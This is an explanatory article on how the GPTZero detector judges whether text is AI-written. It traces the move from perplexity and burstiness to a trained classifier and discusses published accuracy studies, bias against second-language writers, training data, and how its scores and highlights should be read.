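# How GPTZero detects AI-written text: from perplexity and burstiness to a trained classifier

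## How did the first GPTZero tell machine writing from human writing?

GPTZero is a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Edward Tian, then in his final year at Princeton, put the first version online on 2 January 2023, about a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Michigan Public (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people tried it within a week. In June 2026 Superhuman, the software company formerly called Grammarly, announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero.

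The first version of GPTZero used two statistics, perplexity and burstiness. GPTZero replaced both with a trained neural network in autumn 2023. The two statistics are still worth understanding, partly because dozens of other detectors relied mainly on them, according to Tian in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*.

A detector can wrongly label human text as AI, or it can miss AI text. The false positive rate is the share of human texts it labels as AI, and recall is the share of AI texts it labels as AI. Labeling more texts as AI usually raises both rates. In a January 2023 interview for Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?*, Tian claimed a recall above 98% on ChatGPT's writing and a false positive rate below 2%. He did not say which texts he had tested. He also warned teachers not to treat a result as proof: "I don't want anybody making definitive decisions."

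### Perplexity

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A detector instead runs the model over a finished text and records, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next.

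Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but that number shrinks with every added token, so a long text would always look less likely than a short one. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token. Suppose a four-token text gets the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms average −1.04, so the text's perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. Predicting this text was about as hard as guessing among three equally likely tokens. A second text with the probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.05 has an average logarithm of −2.70 and a perplexity of about 15.

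The detector's premise is that a language model mostly picks tokens to which it gives high probability, so a similar model will also find its output easy to predict. People choose words for other reasons and use unlikely ones more often. Tian's example is the sentence "Hi there, I am an AI _", where "assistant" gives a low perplexity and "potato" a much higher one. The company's help page uses "detector" instead of "potato", which is perhaps the better example because it shows that a word can make perfect sense and still raise the score if it is less expected.

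Tian's rule of thumb was that a text with a perplexity above 85 more likely than not has a human author, though he added that perplexity has no absolute scale. A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it and varies with the kind of writing. Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to score 500 human abstracts of scientific papers. The mean perplexity was 43, with a standard deviation of 14, so hardly any of the abstracts can have reached 85.

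### Burstiness

Burstiness was meant to recover some of the information lost in averaging perplexity over a document. Tian describes it as a measure of how much writing patterns and perplexity vary over the document. He reasons that people avoid writing the same kind of sentence twice in a row, while a model applies one rule for choosing words throughout. A whole page at the same level of predictability is more suspicious than a single machine-like sentence, which a person may well write by accident.

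One four-sentence document might have sentence perplexities of 20, 22, 21 and 19, and another 15, 90, 40 and 120. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is about 1.1 for the first and about 41 for the second. The first document's perplexities vary little, as Tian expected of a machine. The second has the spikes he expected of a person, even though its opening sentence is the most predictable of all eight and its average perplexity, 66, is below 85.

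The standard deviation is only an illustration here. GPTZero's own explanations define burstiness in words and give no formula, so nobody outside the company can recompute a GPTZero burstiness score from what it has published. Outsiders define the term differently. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) defines it as the standard deviation of the sentence perplexities. Tarım and Onan define it as their variance, but in their own experiment they measure variation in sentence length. Tian also spoke of sentence length in his January interview.

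### From two numbers to a verdict

The scoring model is uncertain too. GPTZero describes it only as "similar to language models like ChatGPT". Outsiders usually name GPT-2, which is a reasonable guess but not confirmed. The 2023 paper on training-based detection says that a fine-tuned GPT-2 produces the scores, but the same passage gets the decision rule backwards, treating high perplexity as a sign of AI. Ailiverse (2023) used GPT-2 in an unofficial imitation posted four weeks after the launch, which is weak evidence about the original. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) provide somewhat better evidence in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, and wrote that most of them used GPT-2 because it was accessible and took little computing power to run.

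According to Raschka's *What Are the Different Approaches for Detecting Content Generated by LLMs*, the early web version of GPTZero returned a perplexity score and a plot of each sentence's score. It gave no verdict, so users had to compare texts and draw their own conclusions. Raschka liked this because it kept people from trusting a label blindly.

GPTZero soon added labels and more inputs. According to its *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the detector of that period combined the two measures with "several other features", and burstiness had no set threshold. Tian counts the statistics as one of seven "indicators", alongside a text search and a deep learning component. Tarım and Onan suggest that the measures went into a small classifier such as logistic regression, which weights each measure and converts the sum into a probability. That is plausible, but they offer it as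 an example, and the company's explanations contain no weights.

Anyone who tested GPTZero in 2023 after its first few weeks was probably testing a blend of methods, so the mistakes they found can't all be attributed to perplexity and burstiness.

### Predictable people and unpredictable machines

A detector that relies on perplexity alone can work well on one kind of writing and poorly on another. In *Ghostbuster*, Verma, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) built a detector that used only a perplexity threshold. They tested it on student essays, news and creative writing, each time setting the threshold on the other two. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of AI texts the detector catches with the share of flagged texts that really are AI. A perfect detector scores 100. The threshold scored 93.4 on essays, 71.9 on news and 49.0 on creative writing.

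On the same three kinds of text, GPTZero scored 83.9, 91.5 and 93.1. Its extra features evidently made it more consistent, although it did worst on student essays, which were what teachers wanted it for. These scores somewhat overstate its performance, because Verma and colleagues adjusted its cut-off so that the share of texts it flagged matched the true share of AI texts, which a teacher checking homework wouldn't know.

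Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and inferring authorship from that can fail. The most famous example involves the US Constitution. In April 2023, a screenshot circulated in which GPTZero labelled part of it as likely to be "written entirely by AI". Tian told Ars Technica, for a July 2023 article by Benj Edwards, that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of language models, so the models learn to generate similar text, and GPTZero "predicts text likely to be generated by large language models".

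This explanation describes the method correctly, but it also reveals a problem. The score reflects how readily a model would produce the words, whereas a teacher wants to know whether a model actually wrote them. The Constitution is an extreme case, since few students write prose that models have been trained on thousands of times. But ordinary stock phrases, such as Edwards's example "I'd like a cup of coffee", score low for a related reason.

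Errors in the other direction could be far more common. In *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write abstracts of research papers from the title alone, complete abstracts from the first half of a human one, and polish human abstracts by rewriting them sentence by sentence. For each task and discipline, they gave GPTZero 300 pairs of a human abstract and its machine counterpart. For the completed abstracts, they submitted only the second half. The table gives GPTZero's recall.

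| ChatGPT's part | Computer science | Physics | Humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the abstract | 30.3% | 25.3% | 72.0% |
| Completed it | 17.0% | 6.0% | 43.7% |
| Polished it | 1.7% | 2.3% | 20.3% |

The nine figures average 24.3%. It is debatable whether polished abstracts should count as AI writing, but excluding them raises the average only to about 32%. GPTZero correctly identified between 94.3% and 100% of the human abstracts, so nearly all of its errors were failures to flag machine text. Liu and colleagues note in the detectors' defense that nobody had trained them specifically on academic writing. Technical vocabulary may also explain part of the gap between physics and the humanities, because rare terms raise perplexity whether a person or a machine writes them.

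The result was milder for coursework. For *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected ten questions per course from teachers at New York University Abu Dhabi, with three student answers and three ChatGPT answers to each. GPTZero missed 32% of the ChatGPT answers on average, according to the review *AI for scientific integrity*. It missed 95% after an automatic paraphrasing tool reworded them.

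A user could evade detection with ChatGPT alone. Liang and colleagues used it to generate 31 college application essays, and the best of the seven detectors they tested caught all of them. They then told ChatGPT to "elevate" the essays with literary language. Perplexity rose, and no detector caught more than 13% of the revised essays.

Some models can reach human levels of perplexity without any such instruction, at least when they rephrase human text. Tarım and Onan asked two models to rephrase human abstracts that had a mean perplexity of 43.0. LLaMA, which writes one token after another, produced text with a mean perplexity of 18.4. LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in many masked tokens at once and revises them, averaged 44.6. But LLaDA's rephrasings kept more of the human wording, and when it wrote abstracts from the title alone, its perplexity was only 17.3, lower than LLaMA's. Tarım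 and Onan also calculated perplexity themselves and did not run GPTZero on the texts.

### Writers working in a second language

Detectors made the opposite error with people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and compared the results with those for 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers accessed the detectors on 15 March 2023, when GPTZero still used perplexity and burstiness.

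The seven detectors' average false positive rate was 61.22% on the TOEFL essays and 5.19% on the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The paper plots each detector's results in a chart but does not give GPTZero's rate in the text. GPTZero must have flagged at least the 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged, or 19.8%. It is a mistake to quote the 61% average as GPTZero's own rate.

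Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to predictable wording. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's word choices, the average rate of AI labels fell to 11.77%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. The rewritten American essays were no longer purely human, so those flags are not clear false positives, but both results show how strongly the labels depended on vocabulary.

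The sample was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and it came from one website and one kind of exam. Besides having different first languages, TOEFL candidates and American thirteen-year-olds write for different readers about different topics. Research abstracts provide some further support. Among 1,574 papers accepted by a 2023 machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the rest, and the gap remained after an adjustment for review scores. It seems safe to conclude that perplexity puts second-language writers at a disadvantage, but it is much less clear how large that disadvantage was in GPTZero.

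The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) explains that a finding of misconduct can get these writers suspended or expelled, and they can then lose their student visas. The article also suggests that dropping perplexity may not be enough, because a classifier trained on examples will see many AI texts in simple language and may still learn to associate simple language with AI. An executive at Turnitin, a rival detection company, conceded that its tool learns to treat more complex writing as more likely human, but denied that this made it biased.

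GPTZero says it has solved this problem through training. The company says it tags educational texts during training, adds essays by groups at risk of being falsely flagged to the training data, and uses a separate classifier to predict whether a text probably comes from a second-language writer, so that the detector can take this into account. It has since reported steady progress. At one time, GPTZero reported a false positive rate of 1% on second-language writing. Its competitor Pangram cites an earlier GPTZero figure of 1.1% on 91 essays, which is one essay.

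In its newest results, from November 2026, GPTZero ran version 5.0 on essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of argumentative writing by American students in grades 6 to 12, and reported no false positives on 914 essays by English learners. It also reported none on the original 91 TOEFL essays or on 13,461 longer texts by non-native writers from five other collections. GPTZero measured all of this itself, and says the PERSUADE result came from "internal testing".

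Zero errors in 914 essays is still a strong result. If those essays were a random sample of English learners' writing, the true false positive rate would very probably be below about 0.33%. The 91 TOEFL essays can only rule out rates above roughly 3%, and they have been public since 2023, so any developer could have tuned a detector on them. GPTZero states that it did not train on the PERSUADE essays it tested, but if it trained on the rest of that collection, the test was easier than essays from an unfamiliar classroom would be. A detector that never flagged a learner's essay would also have a perfect false positive rate, and because these tests contain only human writing, they don't measure how much AI text submitted by the same students would be missed.

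Independent evidence on the later detector is more limited and less reassuring. In 2025 Pratama, of Stony Brook University's libraries, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on research abstracts. Some were written by people, some by newer models, and some by people whose text a model then made more readable. Pratama found trade-offs between accuracy and bias that disproportionately affected non-native speakers, but reported this finding for the three tools together. The test also used a version of GPTZero older than 5.0.

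## How does the trained classifier that replaced them work?

Tian chose perplexity and burstiness because he expected human and machine writing to differ on them. A trained classifier instead learns from examples which differences to use. The developers give it many texts, each labeled as human or machine writing, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. It may end up relying on vocabulary, sentence structure or something the developers would never have thought of, and they can't easily find out which.

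In a short online lesson, GPTZero explains that its model turns each text into a list of numbers that captures its style. Texts in a similar style get similar numbers, so human and AI texts form two overlapping clusters. The developers draw a boundary between the clusters and place it to limit false positives, because GPTZero considers missed AI texts less harmful. The real detector is a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers called weights.

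### When did GPTZero stop using perplexity?

The change took several months. Alex Cui, GPTZero's co-founder and chief technology officer, described the first step in *Deep Learning Model Updates* in July 2023. He wrote that the June model combined the earlier statistical methods with deep learning, mainly because the detector had been missing too much text by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On a difficult set of GPT-4 and human texts, he reported, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, rose from 0.85 to 0.95. The new model still caught only a little over 60% of the GPT-4 texts when it was set to label 99% of the human texts correctly.

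GPTZero deployed another deep learning model on 22 August. In *GPTZero Improves with Diverse Data, Surpasses Competitor AI Detectors*, Cui attributed its better results to more varied data, including schoolwork, newspapers and social media posts. He also wrote that the company had fine-tuned the model on its "validation dataset". This may just be loose wording, but if he meant it literally it would be a mistake, because developers keep validation data out of training so they can check the model on it. A month later, Cui's conference slides, *Humans Deserve the Truth* (2023), listed the parts of the method as large datasets, deep learning models, a search for matches with known human sources, and fixes for ways of evading the detector, but did not list perplexity.

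None of these announcements says that GPTZero had dropped perplexity. The clearest statement is in a notice that now appears above Tian's explanation of perplexity and burstiness. It says GPTZero has not used either measure since autumn 2023. The notice links to a technical report from February 2026, so GPTZero must have posted the current version more than two years after the change.

Other statements by the company contradict the notice. Below it, Tian's older text still counts the statistics among the seven "indicators" of the upgraded detector. In September 2025, a GPTZero help page still said that burstiness and perplexity "are used by our detector". By 24 July 2026, GPTZero had added the notice to that page and changed the sentence to the past tense. Barlow's *How AI Content Detectors Work To Check For AI*, on the company's blog, dates the move to deep learning to autumn 2023, but also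 calls perplexity "a key indicator of AI-generated text" and describes a system with seven components. GPTZero's *Make groundbreaking insights with AI detection* lists both measures among the things AI detectors commonly look for, then says that its own model considers "hundreds of factors".

The notice is probably correct. The 2026 technical report covers the detector in much more detail than any of these pages, and no step it describes calculates the perplexity or burstiness of a submitted text. The conflicting passages look like old explanations that nobody updated. A student who looked up the detector's method in September 2025 to contest an accusation would have found the wrong one.

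### Familiar and unfamiliar text

In the technical report *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) say they chose a trained classifier for its "superior in-distribution performance", meaning it is more accurate on texts that resemble its training data. All ten authors worked at the company when they did the research. They also argue that statistical detectors have become less effective because they score text with old, openly available models that no longer resemble the closed models behind the most popular chatbots. A trained classifier needs only samples of a chatbot's writing, which anyone with access to the chatbot can generate.

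A trained detector needs a lot of varied data. Without it, Adam and colleagues write, the detector has limited success on new kinds of writing and new language models. They admit that blind spots can remain even after careful work on the data, and give the example of text from weaker models such as GPT-2. Text from a weaker model can therefore be harder to detect than text from a stronger one if the classifier was trained on too little of it. They also warn that results on familiar text are "overly optimistic" and can hide large differences between detectors on unfamiliar text.

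On 29 December 2023, GPTZero began introducing a new version of its website that, for a time, displayed an uncertainty score. GPTZero explained that low certainty meant a text was very unlike those in the training set, and advised caution with the result.

### Training data

GPTZero regularly collects public datasets of human and AI writing. It also generates AI texts by prompting models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as open models that anyone can download. Some of the AI texts used in training are paraphrased or otherwise deliberately altered so that the classifier also learns to recognize disguised AI writing. Adam and colleagues break down the database by type of text, and the total is about 28.5 million documents.

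| Type of text | Documents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| News | 16 million | 56% |
| Web articles | 8 million | 28% |
| Encyclopedia | 2.8 million | 10% |
| Academic | 1.25 million | 4% |
| Essays | 234,000 | 0.8% |
| Reviews | 173,000 | 0.6% |
| Questions and answers | 65,000 | 0.2% |
| Conversation | 32,000 | 0.1% |

Essays make up less than 1% of the database, which is surprisingly little for a tool sold to schools. There are 68 news articles for every essay. But 234,000 essays is still a lot, and the table shows what GPTZero has stored, which may differ greatly from what it uses in training. Adam and colleagues say that a database this large lets them prioritize certain types of text, so essays may count for much more than their share suggests. The table also doesn't separate human from AI essays, so we can't tell how many of the essays students wrote.

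The conversation texts have a different problem because they are all AI-written. If GPTZero trained on them without adding human conversations, the classifier could learn to treat all conversational writing as AI-written. The company's development process includes a data-balancing step that may prevent this, but Adam and colleagues do not explain how it works.

Formatting can mislead a classifier in the same way. Adam and colleagues illustrate this with two texts from a collection of scientific papers. The human one, which begins "many lepidopteran insects are agricultural pests", is entirely in lowercase and has stray spaces before its punctuation. The AI one, about quantum field theory, has normal capitals and spacing. If the rest of the collection follows the same pattern, a classifier can separate the two classes by capital letters alone. It would score nearly perfectly on other texts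 from that collection without learning anything about authorship, but it would label a real scientist's abstract as AI because it contained capitals.

GPTZero looks for such biases with statistical methods and by having people inspect the datasets. It also removes extra spaces from a submitted text before scoring it. To study the effect of formatting, the company took about 2,000 documents with bold type and another 2,000 with lists, and made a copy of each without the formatting. A detector that judges the writing alone should give both versions about the same result. Adam and colleagues describe these test sets but do not report how GPTZero did on them.

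### The training objective

In training, the classifier makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how wrong it was, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the loss smaller. This happens again and again over the training texts. GPTZero's loss has two parts:

L = L_doc + αL_sent

L_doc is the error on the whole document. The classifier divides probability among three classes, human, AI and mixed, and L_doc is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so a confident wrong prediction adds a large loss.

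L_sent applies the same idea to individual sentences, but with only two classes, human and AI. Adam and colleagues left out a mixed class for sentences because a mixed sentence has no clear definition. α sets the weight of the sentence errors relative to the document error.

For example, a mixed document might contain one human sentence and one AI sentence. If the classifier gives the mixed class a probability of 0.5, L_doc is 0.69. If it gives the human sentence a 0.1 probability of being AI and the AI sentence 0.6, the sentence losses are 0.11 and 0.51, which average 0.31. If α were 0.5, the total loss would be 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.85. The real value of α is secret, and averaging over sentences is an assumption here, though it is common practice.

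Training on both errors together lets the detector score the document and all its sentences in one run. The formula doesn't show how GPTZero trains the detector to make finer distinctions, such as distinguishing AI text from human text that a model has polished.

### Long documents

A neural network of this kind can only process a limited number of tokens at once, so GPTZero splits longer documents into consecutive, non-overlapping windows and scores each one separately. It then puts the windows' sentence scores in their original order and combines their document scores into one result.

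The verdict can depend on how GPTZero combines the probabilities from different windows. If three windows get AI probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.37, their median is 0.1 and their maximum is 0.9. Adam and colleagues mention all three methods as examples but don't say which one GPTZero uses.

Averaging the windows' predictions could also miss mixed documents. If a person wrote the first window and a model wrote the second, averaging two confident and correct predictions would give the document about a 50% chance of being human, a 50% chance of being AI, and almost no chance of being mixed, even though it is mixed. GPTZero adjusts the combined probabilities before showing them, partly to turn doubtful AI and mixed results into human ones, but it has not explained whether the adjustment solves this problem.

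### Disputes and retraining

Users can dispute a result they believe is wrong. GPTZero groups the disputed documents by similarity to find recurring errors and types of writing that its data doesn't cover well, then decides what to collect and generate next. Adam and colleagues do not say whether the disputed documents themselves become training examples. Training on them would be risky, because a student who did use AI can also dispute the result. Disputes probably reveal more false positives than missed AI texts, because a falsely accused writer has good reason to complain, while a teacher who sees a human label usually can't tell that it is wrong.

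When it launched version 5.0, GPTZero also began paying for false positives, partly so that "the model can get better". It offers $100 for each accepted example of at least 300 words of published human writing that the detector rates as 75% AI or more. The first person to find such a passage of at least 750 words from 2020 or earlier gets $1,000. Claimants must prove that a human wrote the text, so these examples are more reliable than ordinary disputes. But few school essays are published, so the $100 offer will bring in little of the writing that teachers check.

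Adam and Cui, in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, count 15 model releases in 2025, or about one every three and a half weeks. They attribute the releases to new types of text, new methods of disguising AI writing and new features. They also complain, fairly, that academic papers treat detectors as if they never changed. One paper they cite used a January 2025 version of GPTZero but named the version only in its supplementary data files.

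According to *GPTZero’s Massive AI Detector Update for Summer 2025* (Napier, 2025), the company updated most of its training data for model 3.7b, adding texts by newer language models and human texts with corrections from common grammar apps. OpenAI released GPT-5 too late for its writing to be included, but the detector still caught 95.0% of GPT-5 texts at a 1% false positive rate. GPTZero reported that the detector caught 97.6% after training on GPT-5's writing, which cut the share of missed texts roughly in half.

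These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that the classifier can recognize a new model's writing if it is similar enough to that of earlier models. Training on a model's writing doesn't guarantee good results. The same release detected only 89.9% of texts by OpenAI's o3, although its training data included o3's writing.

### What GPTZero keeps secret

Adam and colleagues disclose the general design of the detector and withhold most of what an outsider would need to rebuild it.

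| | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Size of the database by type of text, main suppliers of AI models | Mix used in training, share of altered texts, most generation prompts |
| Model | Classes, form of the loss | Architecture, value of α and other hyperparameters (settings the developers choose) |
| Long documents | Division into separate windows | Length of the windows, method of combining them |

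Adam and colleagues print several prompts that they used to polish human texts, and they report the detector's typical response time, 480 milliseconds, and the type of chip it runs on. Some secrecy about the rest is reasonable, because a full description would help people evade the detector and help competitors copy it. As a result, outsiders can test GPTZero's answers but can't check how it produces them, or whether student essays get enough weight in training.

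The technical report also doesn't mention the search for known human sources from Cui's slides, which could in principle protect famous texts such as the US Constitution. It omits the separate classifier for second-language writers too, though GPTZero still describes it on its technology page. The newest version tested in the report is 4.1b, so the details may have changed again for 5.0.

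## What do the labels, percentages and highlighted sentences mean?

If a detector with only two classes reports that an essay is "50% AI", the number could mean that a model wrote half of the essay, or that the whole essay is as likely to be human-written as AI-written. A teacher might ask about particular paragraphs in the first case, but in the second the score is no real evidence either way. Adam and colleagues say that the mixed class resolves this ambiguity because it separates the detector's confidence from the amount of AI text.

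Adam and Cui date the mixed class to mid-2023, but GPTZero first showed it to some website visitors in a December 2023 update and extended it to everyone on the site on 17 January 2024. The company warned that AI probabilities might now look lower because the new model split the old AI probability between AI and mixed. An equally suspicious text that used to get 80% AI might now get 45% AI and 35% mixed.

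### The finer labels

GPTZero divides two of its three classes further. The current scheme, according to GPTZero's *What do AI subclass categories mean?*, is as follows.

| Class | Subclass | How the text came about |
|---|---|---|
| Human | None | A person wrote it |
| AI | Pure AI | A model wrote it, with no meaningful human editing |
| AI | AI paraphrased | A model wrote it, and a tool or a person reworded it to disguise its origin |
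| Mixed | Concatenated | Someone combined human passages with AI passages |
| Mixed | Polished | A person wrote it, and a model edited it |

The sources disagree about whether "polished" belongs under AI or mixed. The technical report by Adam and colleagues puts it under AI. Napier's *Behind the Scenes*, which announced the label, puts it under mixed, as does the company's benchmarking page by Adam and Cui. The help page is probably the best guide because it describes what the detector returns to customers. A student who asks ChatGPT to tidy up her own essay should therefore get "mixed", not "AI".

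When Adam and Cui compare GPTZero with other detectors in the company's accuracy tests, they count every mixed result as AI, including results in the polished subclass.

### One document, several numbers

Suppose a student writes five sentences and adds five from ChatGPT. The detector scores each AI sentence 0.98 and each human sentence 0.02. The average is 0.50, but there is very little uncertainty here, since every sentence score is close to 0 or 1. The detector could label this document mixed with a probability of 0.95. GPTZero's API, the interface that lets other programs use the detector, would return something like this:

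| Quantity | API field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | `class_probabilities` | human 0.02, AI 0.03, mixed 0.95 |
| Most likely class | `predicted_class` | mixed |
| Sentence scores | `generated_prob` | 0.98 for five, 0.02 for five |
| Average sentence score | `average_generated_prob` | 0.50 |
| Probability that AI wrote all of it | `completely_generated_prob` | 0.03 |
| Whether to highlight a sentence | `highlight_sentence_for_ai` | true for five of ten |

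A further field, `document_classification`, would say MIXED. The share of AI sentences is 50%, which a customer can get by counting the highlighted ones.

A second document might have ten sentences that all score 0.50. Its average is also 0.50, but the scores don't indicate who wrote any of it, and the class probabilities might be 0.40 for human, 0.35 for AI and 0.25 for mixed. Saying that half the text is AI-written would be correct for the first document but only a guess for this one.

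Some of these field names come from GPTZero's *单字符串人工智能检测*, a Chinese copy of the API reference from April 2024. It lists `average_generated_prob` and `completely_generated_prob` without defining them, so the table's descriptions are based on their names. The page also lists fields for perplexity and burstiness, although GPTZero says it stopped using those measures about half a year earlier. The company may have kept the fields so that customers' programs wouldn't break. Researchers who test GPTZero have to choose which of the API's fields to use, and that choice has caused a dispute.

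The percentages on the website are class probabilities. According to GPTZero, "100% AI" indicates high confidence that AI wrote the whole document, not the share of sentences it wrote. For mixed documents, the website separately gives the number of sentences that are likely AI-generated.

The AI percentage can mislead when read alone. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* shows a human-written article that ChatGPT had polished, which scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. GPTZero correctly labeled it mixed, but someone who looked only at "4% AI" would conclude that ChatGPT had hardly changed it.

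### How far to trust a percentage

According to GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, a class probability of 90% means the detector is right 90% of the time on similar documents. A detector with this property is well calibrated. Adam concedes in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* that perfect calibration is nearly impossible.

Adam and colleagues measured the calibration error on 27,000 internal samples. They grouped predictions by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a group had an average confidence of 90% and 83% of its predictions were correct, its difference would be 0.07.

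Adam and colleagues measured the calibration error before and after the detector's last step, which turns low-confidence AI and mixed results into human ones. The step reduced the error only from 0.074 to 0.070, so the percentages were still off by about seven points on average. They justify the step partly by saying that most users won't set their own thresholds. They don't report how many false accusations it prevents or how much AI text it lets through, which would be more useful to know.

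Because of the adjustment, a "human" label can mean that the detector found strong signs of human writing or just too little evidence of AI. The confidence statement next to the label helps tell these apart. For a doubtful text, the website displays a message that GPTZero is uncertain and that the document "would likely be considered human" if it had to choose. GPTZero advises users to treat this result as no clear signal either way.

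GPTZero has described its confidence levels inconsistently. Its help page gives an error rate below 2% for "highly confident", around 10% for "moderately confident", and 14% or more for "uncertain". According to its technology page, the average error at high confidence is below 1%. According to its API page, the detector at high confidence correctly classifies 99.1% of human articles and 98.4% of AI articles. With equal numbers of each, the average error would be 1.25%.

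The probability that a particular accused student is innocent also depends on how many students used AI, so none of these is that probability. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 900 of them written by humans, and the detector is highly confident about all of them. At the API page's rates, it would wrongly flag about 8 human essays and correctly flag about 98 AI essays, so roughly one flagged essay in 13 would be human. GPTZero now reports a much lower false positive rate for version 5.0, which would make such errors far rarer.

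API customers can also set their own thresholds. GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* suggests catching more AI text by changing a human or mixed result to AI unless its probability is above 65%. This rule is blunt, since it would label a document AI even if its probabilities were 60% human, 35% mixed and 5% AI. GPTZero discourages making the detector more sensitive for academic work. It also suggests an opposite rule, which changes AI and mixed results below 80% to human. Under that rule, the 79% mixed result that Adam used to introduce the three classes would have become human.

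### Highlighted sentences

GPTZero says its first sentence highlighter used a hidden Markov model. Such a model assumes that each sentence has a hidden state, here human or AI, which tends to carry over to the next sentence. It infers the most likely sequence of states from the text.

Suppose the state stays the same from one sentence to the next 90% of the time, and one sentence looks three times as likely to come from AI as from a person. If the sentences on both sides are human, labeling this one AI requires two changes of state, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Labeling it human requires none, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The 81 to 1 odds in favor of human outweigh the 3 to 1 odds in favor of AI, so the model would not highlight the sentence. These numbers are only an illustration, as GPTZero gives no details of its own version.

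The current detector scores the sentences and the document in one run, and a sentence's score depends on the text around it. Adam notes in *How We're Making Advanced Scan Highlighting Even More Accurate* that scanning a document one paragraph at a time can therefore give different results from scanning all of it. A teacher who pastes in only one suspicious paragraph will probably get a less reliable result, since GPTZero says that accuracy is lower for paragraphs than for documents, and lowest for sentences. GPTZero advises against relying on sentence results alone to decide whether an essay contains AI text. If the whole document is labeled AI or mixed, the highlighting suggests where to look.

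A sentence can have a high score and still contribute little to the verdict. GPTZero developed a method to measure that contribution, which Adam and colleagues call Deep Scan and the website appears to call Advanced Scan. It adapts two existing techniques: saliency, which identifies the tokens whose change would affect the prediction most, and occlusion, which removes part of the text to see how the prediction changes. GPTZero tries to imitate real editing, in which writers mostly replace words with synonyms or delete them.

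If a document's AI probability is 0.95 with a sentence and 0.80 without it, that sentence adds 0.15. If the probability instead rises to 0.97 without it, the sentence was making the document look more human. But deleting a very machine-like sentence may barely change the probability. GPTZero's *Understanding AI Detection Results with Deep Analysis*, which describes an earlier version of the feature, explains that the detector focuses on overall style, structure and content, so the remaining sentences can keep the probability high.

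Adam and colleagues tested Deep Scan on 100 documents. They removed between 5% and 50% of the sentences, starting with those Deep Scan ranked most important, and measured how far the AI probability fell. They did the same with the sentences that had the highest sentence scores. They conclude that Deep Scan finds the most important sentences, but concede that its choices may be suboptimal because it can't fully capture how people edit. They write that the sentences are at least correlated with the predictions, "even if they are not necessarily causal".

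This caveat perhaps understates the evidence in one respect, because deleting sentences and scoring the text again does test what causes the detector's result. But the test deletes many sentences at once, so it can't confirm the effect of each one. Adam and colleagues don't compare Deep Scan with deleting sentences at random, which would show how much of the drop comes from having less text. Even a sentence that strongly affects the result may be human-written.

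Adam later changed how Advanced Scan handles long documents. It used to measure each sentence's effect on the score of the whole document, where the other sentences obscured it. Now it measures the effect within a chunk of several hundred tokens, so editing the conclusion no longer changes the highlighting in the introduction. On a long document, a highlighted sentence may therefore have affected the result for its own chunk much more than the result for the whole document.

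The highlight colors don't help much unless the reader knows which view they come from. In Advanced Scan, yellow marks sentences that pushed the result toward AI, and green marks those that pushed it toward human. In the ordinary view that Napier described, yellow marked AI sentences in a mixed document, but light green marked human sentences that AI had edited.

### What counts as polished?

To create training examples of polished text, GPTZero gives a human document to a language model with an instruction such as "Please polish this text to improve its overall quality". GPTZero keeps the result only if its similarity to the original falls between two limits. Results that are too similar could train the detector to mistake human writing for polished writing, and the model could have produced a result that is too different without using the original at all.

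Adam and colleagues measure similarity with the Levenshtein ratio, which is based on the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They prefer it to comparing lists of numbers that represent the texts' meaning, because such comparisons often miss differences in style. They don't disclose the two limits.

Napier illustrates the selection with a news article about Scottish mountain plants. GPTZero rejected one polished version as too similar because the model mostly swapped words, such as "contributed" for "led". It rejected another as too different because the model reorganized the article and rewrote nearly every sentence. Real users produce both kinds of text. A lightly corrected essay will probably be labeled human and a heavily rewritten one AI, although in both cases a person wrote a draft and a model edited it.

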